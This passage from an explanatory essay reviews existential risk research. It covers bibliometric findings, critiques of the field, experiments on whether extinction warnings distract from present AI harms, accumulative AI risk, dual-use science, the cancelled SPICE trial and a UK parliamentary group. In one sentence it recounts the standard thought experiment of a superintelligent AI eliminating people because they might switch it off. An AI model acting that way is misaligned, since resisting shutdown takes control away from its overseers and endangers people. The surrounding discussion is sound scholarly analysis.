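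O'Connor argues that conservatism could arise this way but doesn't claim to have shown that it did. The model leaves out individual choice and the pressure on young researchers to publish quickly, which might favour safe projects. It also counts credit, which isn't the same as knowledge. Currie lists the difficulty of passing on risky success among the causes of conservatism, and accepts that O'Connor's results are a reason to pause before blaming competition.

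### How broad is the field now?

In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) carried out the first systematic statistical review of the field's literature. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. They grouped the documents by shared references, assuming that works citing the same sources are probably about similar things. They then removed groups that had little to do with global catastrophe, since "existential risk" can also mean a threat to one person or one industry. This left 1,105 documents for the main review.

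They identified ten clusters: foundations of the field, artificial intelligence, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism (the use of technology to overcome human limitations), food security and resilience, risk management, reasoning about risk, and emerging biotechnology. Output grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Early work was largely philosophical. More specific topics came later, such as food security, which became a distinct cluster in 2015.

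The field's subject matter has become much broader, though much of the change began before the special issue. Its authors are less varied than its subjects. Authors in the United States and Britain contributed around 60 per cent of the publications. About 75 per cent of authors were male, judging by their first names, and none of the ten most prolific was a woman. Attention to the different dangers is also uneven. About a quarter of each year's publications concern AI, while nuclear war has no cluster of its own and ecosystem collapse receives surprisingly little study.

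Shared references are also only a rough sign of multidisciplinary work, since a climate scientist and a lawyer can read and cite the same sources without ever working on a problem together. Jehn and colleagues recommend regular workshops across clusters and more connections to neighbouring fields, so they evidently think the separation remains a problem.

A search for two terms also misses relevant work that doesn't use them. Jehn himself co-wrote one of the missing papers, on growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war. Research on nuclear winter is much older than the vocabulary of existential risk and mostly doesn't use it. Much technical work on AI safety appears on internet forums, which the catalogue doesn't cover. Some of the gaps may therefore reflect differences in vocabulary or place of publication more than a lack of research.

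A count of publications also cannot show whether anyone used the findings. Jehn and colleagues report mixed progress on their use. Many countries still leave global catastrophes out of their risk assessments, but a US law led the research organisation RAND to produce an assessment of them in 2024.

### What became of the special issue?

Jehn and colleagues discuss six of the special issue's fourteen papers. They cite Liu, Lauta and Maas among the critics who moved the field away from single hazards, and they place the other five in five different clusters:

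| Paper | Cluster |
|---|---|
| Avin and colleagues | Foundations |
| Kareiva and Carranza | Climate change |
| Halstead | Governance |
| Aicardi and colleagues | Reasoning and risk |
| Denkenberger and Blair | Food security and resilience |

This is good evidence that the issue covered a wide range. It also conflicts with Jehn and colleagues' remark that *Futures*, where all these papers appeared, is used only in the foundations cluster. Perhaps they meant that it is a leading journal only there.

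The six papers the review cites include none of the four on law and policy, although the introduction strongly emphasized practical use. The review cites Currie's paper on creativity for the argument that research on existential risk should be more exploratory, but it doesn't cite the introduction. One review can't show that nobody used the other papers, and a study of chemical weapons or criminal law may have had readers elsewhere.

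Even the papers that proposed new frameworks took time to have an effect. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, judged that the frameworks of Liu and colleagues and Avin and colleagues had so far been little used. By May 2021, Liu and colleagues' paper had 24 citations, while two of Nick Bostrom's best-known papers had 1,046 between them. Bostrom's papers were older, from 2002 and 2013, but they still averaged about 39 citations per paper per year, compared with about 8 for Liu and colleagues' paper.

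### Is the field too narrow to judge these risks?

Carla Zoe Cremer, at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, at CSER, worked in the field they were criticising. They mainly criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which they consider the most influential way of thinking about existential risk. It combines transhumanism with two ethical views: that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, and that effects on the distant future should often decide what we do now. Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold all three beliefs, yet the combination shapes which futures researchers regard as catastrophic.

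They also criticise the field's membership. Its main centres are at a few elite universities, much of its money comes from very rich donors, and moral philosophers from one tradition dominate its highest levels. They object, too, that researchers often treat risk as a list of hazards and put numbers on probabilities that nobody knows well.

Much of this extends the introduction, where Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh also want researchers to study vulnerable systems as well as hazards, learn from other fields, and involve a wider range of people in decisions about technology. Cremer and Kemp go further and ask for citizens' assemblies to deliberate on the field's policy recommendations before governments adopt them. Their reason is partly moral, since ordinary people will bear the risks and may disagree about which are worth taking.

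But Cremer and Kemp also disagree with the introduction in at least three ways. First, they challenge the definition of existential risk that Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh adapted from Bostrom, even though it leaves out his word "desirable". They argue that abstract definitions of this sort can hide a researcher's values without removing them, because someone still has to decide what counts as potential. Cremer and Kemp would separate the scientific study of catastrophe and extinction from the ethical question of which futures are good.

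Cremer and Kemp also want methods that keep speculation to a minimum, though they accept that some is unavoidable. They fear that researchers will otherwise favour whichever danger has the most complete story about how everyone dies. This caution is hard to reconcile with Currie's call for hotter searches, unless researchers speculate freely when looking for possible dangers and become much stricter when deciding which ones to fund.

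The remaining disagreement is about influence. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh encourage researchers to engage with policymakers and technology leaders as well as the public, but Cremer and Kemp think it neither fair nor safe for a homogeneous group of experts to try to influence powerful people directly. Governments have often used security threats to justify emergency powers. They could use the threat of extinction to justify extreme ones, so by this reasoning successful advice could itself create a risk.

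Jehn and colleagues' later figures support the complaint about membership on gender and geography, but don't test the claims about wealth, ideology or who leads the field. The proposed remedy is less certain. Cremer and Kemp cite theoretical work by Hong and Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers outperforms a less diverse group whose members are individually more accurate. But that model assumes the problem-solvers can recognise a better answer once one of them finds it. People trying to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe often can't, however diverse they are, because they may never learn whether their precautions worked.

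## What does the paper say about AI and the governance of powerful technologies?

Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh say very little about AI. They include artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in their list of knock-out events. In a footnote on games that raise questions about existential risk, they mention *Universal Paperclips* and a modification of *Civilization V* that adds AI to the game. In the only longer passage, they quote a criticism of the attention general AI receives and reply in a few sentences.

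The criticism comes from Aicardi, Fothergill and colleagues (2018), in *Accompanying technology development in the Human Brain Project*. The Human Brain Project was a ten-year European research programme that they thought could contribute significantly to AI. They call the growing speculation about general AI (AI able to do most kinds of intellectual work) "somewhat premature", and say it diverts attention from more pressing social and ethical problems with specialised AI. They were less dismissive than the quotation alone suggests, since according to the paper's abstract they discuss how to manage the existential risk potential of general AI as well as the nearer dangers of specialised AI.

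### Three claims in a short reply

Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept that too strong a focus on some risks can blind researchers to others. But they also make three claims in the field's defence:

1. Attention to different kinds of risk need not be zero-sum, so a field can study both near-term threats and more theoretical ones.
2. Work on technologies that are now emerging may help people avoid longer-term threats.
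3. If developers are accountable and a wide range of people take part, someone is more likely to notice catastrophic consequences in time to avert them.

They offer no evidence for any of these. The first is almost impossible to refute as worded, because a single case in which attention to both risks grows is enough to make "need not" true. The empirical question is whether concern about distant dangers usually displaces concern about present ones. The second and third are about cause and effect, and either could be false. For example, public involvement might delay a safety measure as easily as a dangerous project. A moral argument for participation, that people who bear a risk should have a say in it, would hold even if participation made nobody safer.

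### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first claim on members of the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. One group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

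Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter. Only the third experiment used all three measures.

The headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but had no consistent effect on concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily have been chance. Its participants considered AI more capable of causing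 present harms than existential ones, and thought present harms more likely.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, and it doesn't show how institutions divide their money and staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulatory attention have shifted.

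In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) use newspaper articles, blogs and interviews to reconstruct a complaint about talk of existential risk. Critics say that such talk attracts investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies direct attention to the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't yet exist. For each supposed effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it has happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

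Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it increased both investment and worry. They also point out that executives in industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products. They cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models.

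They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they concede that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent an existential catastrophe. Their evidence is also limited, because one governor's decisions in one year are a weak guide to governments in general, and attention to present harms might have grown faster if nobody had been discussing extinction. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risks from AI, so the analysis isn't independent of the dispute, though that doesn't make it wrong.

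### Can present-day AI contribute to an existential catastrophe?

If present harms can lead to existential ones, the two groups of researchers are partly working on the same problem. Ó hÉigeartaigh developed this idea further with his Cambridge colleague Stephen Cave in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They argue that it is a mistake to see issues such as privacy and algorithmic bias as disconnected from the possibility of AI with broad superhuman abilities. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, a paper on research priorities in AI ethics, questions the distinction itself, because people use it inconsistently and it doesn't capture their differences in priorities well.

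The special issue already contained a more concrete case for a connection. Liu and colleagues argue that superintelligence would be enough to cause an existential catastrophe but isn't necessary for one. In one of their examples, surveillance AI that combines hacking, data analysis and autonomous drones could help authorities find someone engineering a pandemic, but it could also give a totalitarian government accurate information about whom to repress. A single application of AI might therefore reduce one existential risk while increasing another.

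Their nuclear example depends on deterrence. A country is less likely to attack first if its enemy has hidden weapons that would survive the attack and could be used to retaliate. If AI located those weapons, they would become vulnerable, and their owner might feel pressure to use them early in a crisis, before losing them. This could happen without a machine making any decision or escaping human control.

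Liu and colleagues also describe a less direct path, in which unemployment, automated cyberattacks and computer-generated propaganda could make people distrust regulators or make countries less willing to cooperate. These problems would not be existential catastrophes in themselves, but governments might then find it harder to deal with engineered diseases and climate change as well as AI. These are sketches without probabilities, but they support the second claim better than anything in the introduction does.

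*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that the harms of existing AI can magnify other existential risks. It is intended as a first step and leaves estimates of likelihood to later research.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the two kinds of path *decisive* and *accumulative*. On the decisive hypothesis, AI could cause an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The usual example is a superintelligent AI that pursues a harmless-sounding goal, such as making paperclips, and eliminates people because they might switch it off. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

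To illustrate the second, Kasirzadeh imagines the world in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and mass surveillance has changed how people behave. Each problem makes the others harder to handle. For instance, people who no longer trust official information are less likely to cooperate in an emergency.

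The accumulative hypothesis resembles the boring apocalypse, with AI as the source of the stresses. Both leave open how likely such a collapse is and whether it would be permanent. Kasirzadeh leaves it to other work to determine how much damage would bring society to the critical threshold.

Even if the hypothesis is correct, it only partly reconciles the two camps. Kasirzadeh accepts that some social harms have no existential implications. An unfair hiring program, for example, may wrong thousands of people without making civilisation more fragile, and it should be fixed because it wrongs them.

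### Was it premature to worry about general AI?

Aicardi and colleagues were responding partly to people who expected machine intelligence to overtake human intelligence soon, and some scepticism about the most confident of those forecasts was reasonable. But as of late 2026, the most capable AI systems are general-purpose models that write software, assist with research and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Studying general AI is no longer premature, even if AI that can match skilled professionals at everything is still decades away.

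The concern probably wasn't premature in 2018 either. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey published that year in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. A survey of opinions can't establish the true probability, but it shows that some researchers in the field shared the concern.

The right time to start also depends on how long the preparations take. If reliable safeguards take 15 years to develop and general AI is 20 years away, researchers can wait at most five years. If general AI is ten years away, they are already five years late. Someone who doesn't know which is true has a reason to begin before the danger is obvious. This doesn't justify spending most of the available money on safeguards for general AI, so Aicardi and colleagues could still have been right that specialised AI deserved more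 attention at the time.

Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh's contrast between specialised and general AI has become less useful for separating present problems from future ones. Swoboda and colleagues recount that Google took Gemini's image generator offline in February 2024 because it produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures. Bias was one of the standard examples of a present harm, but in this case a general-purpose product produced it.

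### Making scientists responsible for misuse

The third claim, that accountability and wider participation make catastrophe less likely, depends on what people would do differently. Several papers in the special issue offer suggestions. Jo Husbands writes about "dual-use" research in the life sciences, which could have great benefits but could also cause harm if misused. One response is to control the research by law, and another is to treat misuse as outside a scientist's concern. Husbands prefers to make concern about misuse part of the general social responsibility of science. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh compare this to avoiding plagiarism, which scientists do as a normal part of their job.

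Scientists have an advantage because they often know before anyone else what their work makes possible. In 2022, researchers showed that an AI system designed to find medicines could generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than known ones, as Swoboda and colleagues report. A regulator who saw only a drug discovery program might not have thought to ask whether it could also design weapons.

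But the comparison with plagiarism is imperfect, because a scientist can avoid plagiarism by not copying, whereas misuse depends on what strangers do with the work years later. A sense of responsibility also does little to stop scientists who intend harm, or to get others to raise a concern when doing so would lose them a grant. Husbands's proposal therefore seems more useful as an addition to legal controls than as a replacement for them.

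Two other papers concern the law. Crowley, Shang and Dando examine how advances in neuroscience could produce new, supposedly non-lethal incapacitating chemicals faster than the Chemical Weapons Convention can adapt. Binder studies the growing use of criminal prosecution after disasters. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh take this growth as a sign that ideas about who is responsible for disasters are changing.

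### The balloon that never flew

Currie's paper in the special issue shows that accountability can have drawbacks. It concerns SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a £1.6 million British project on cooling the planet with reflective particles. The eventual system would have pumped material into the stratosphere through a 20-kilometre pipe. For the far smaller field trial, the team planned to tether a balloon one kilometre up, pump water to it at 100 kilograms an hour and observe the effects of the wind, according to The Engineer's *Cancellation for field study in climate-change project*.

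Hardly anyone involved thought the trial was physically dangerous. But it would have been the first British field test of a geoengineering technology, and it became controversial. The funders had agreed that it couldn't proceed without enough public consultation. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, a scientist said the project never passed this stage. The researchers called off the trial in 2012, citing concerns about governance and intellectual property. The scientist urged that the laboratory and desk work continue.

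The case is difficult because the experiment and the technology carry different risks. Regulators who consider only the balloon and the water have almost nothing to object to, but considering where the research might lead means judging international politics and the future climate, which a laboratory safety committee isn't equipped to do. In *Geoengineering Tensions*, Currie argues that such research needs governance beyond science's traditional boundaries and knowledge beyond what scientists are normally expected to have.

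That kind of governance can also discourage the research. Currie argues that public worry makes geoengineering a poor choice for scientists and their funders. If careful scientists leave the subject, the world may know less about a technology that a government later decides to use in an emergency. The introduction's third claim, that accountability should help a technology achieve its benefits as well as avoid its dangers, is more optimistic. Currie's paper doesn't refute this, but it suggests that the result depends on how the rules affect scientists' incentives.

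### A parliamentary group for people not yet born

In *Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making*, Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2018) address a different gap in accountability. Future people can't vote, so politicians have little electoral reason to protect them. The most immediate proposal was an All-Party Parliamentary Group, an informal body in which members of different parties meet to discuss a subject. Jones and colleagues also wanted a law requiring the government to state the long-term risks of each bill it introduces, and eventually a formal select committee on future generations.

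They launched the group in January 2018. CSER provided its first secretariat, the Labour MP Daniel Zeichner became chair, and Martin Rees was one of the officers. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped the group would be a step towards permanent protection for future generations in the British Parliament.

In *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, weeatquince (2025), a former staff member who did most of the secretariat's work from 2019 to early 2021, describes the group's later history as mixed. The group began that period with about £30,000, and its membership grew from 23 parliamentarians to 100. The review credits the group with helping to bring about a House of Lords committee on risk management, confirmed in 2020, and a 2021 government commitment to review how it assesses risks. It also lists Scottish government plans for a future generations commissioner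 among the early successes.

By December 2025 the results were smaller than the group had hoped. The British government had begun to assess some risks over five years instead of two, but the person now in charge of resilience had no statutory powers, and spending rules had not changed. The public risk register still omitted supervolcanoes and AI risk, although the government discussed AI in other security documents and funded research on AI safety. Scotland still had no commissioner and seemed unlikely to create one soon.

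weeatquince estimates that the group did half of the outside work behind the Lords committee and the risk review, and that there was a 67 per cent chance they would not have happened without it. These are one person's guesses about their own work, but they are not simply self-congratulation. The review lowers its earlier rating of the impact from high to medium, and reduces the group's share of the credit for the Scottish plans from 95 to 45 per cent because other organisations had kept up the pressure.

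The group was also inactive for more than a year. By 2024 its secretariat was one person, who had to stop work because of a family emergency, and the group couldn't afford to hire a replacement. It lost its registration in March 2024 and didn't resume events until November 2025.
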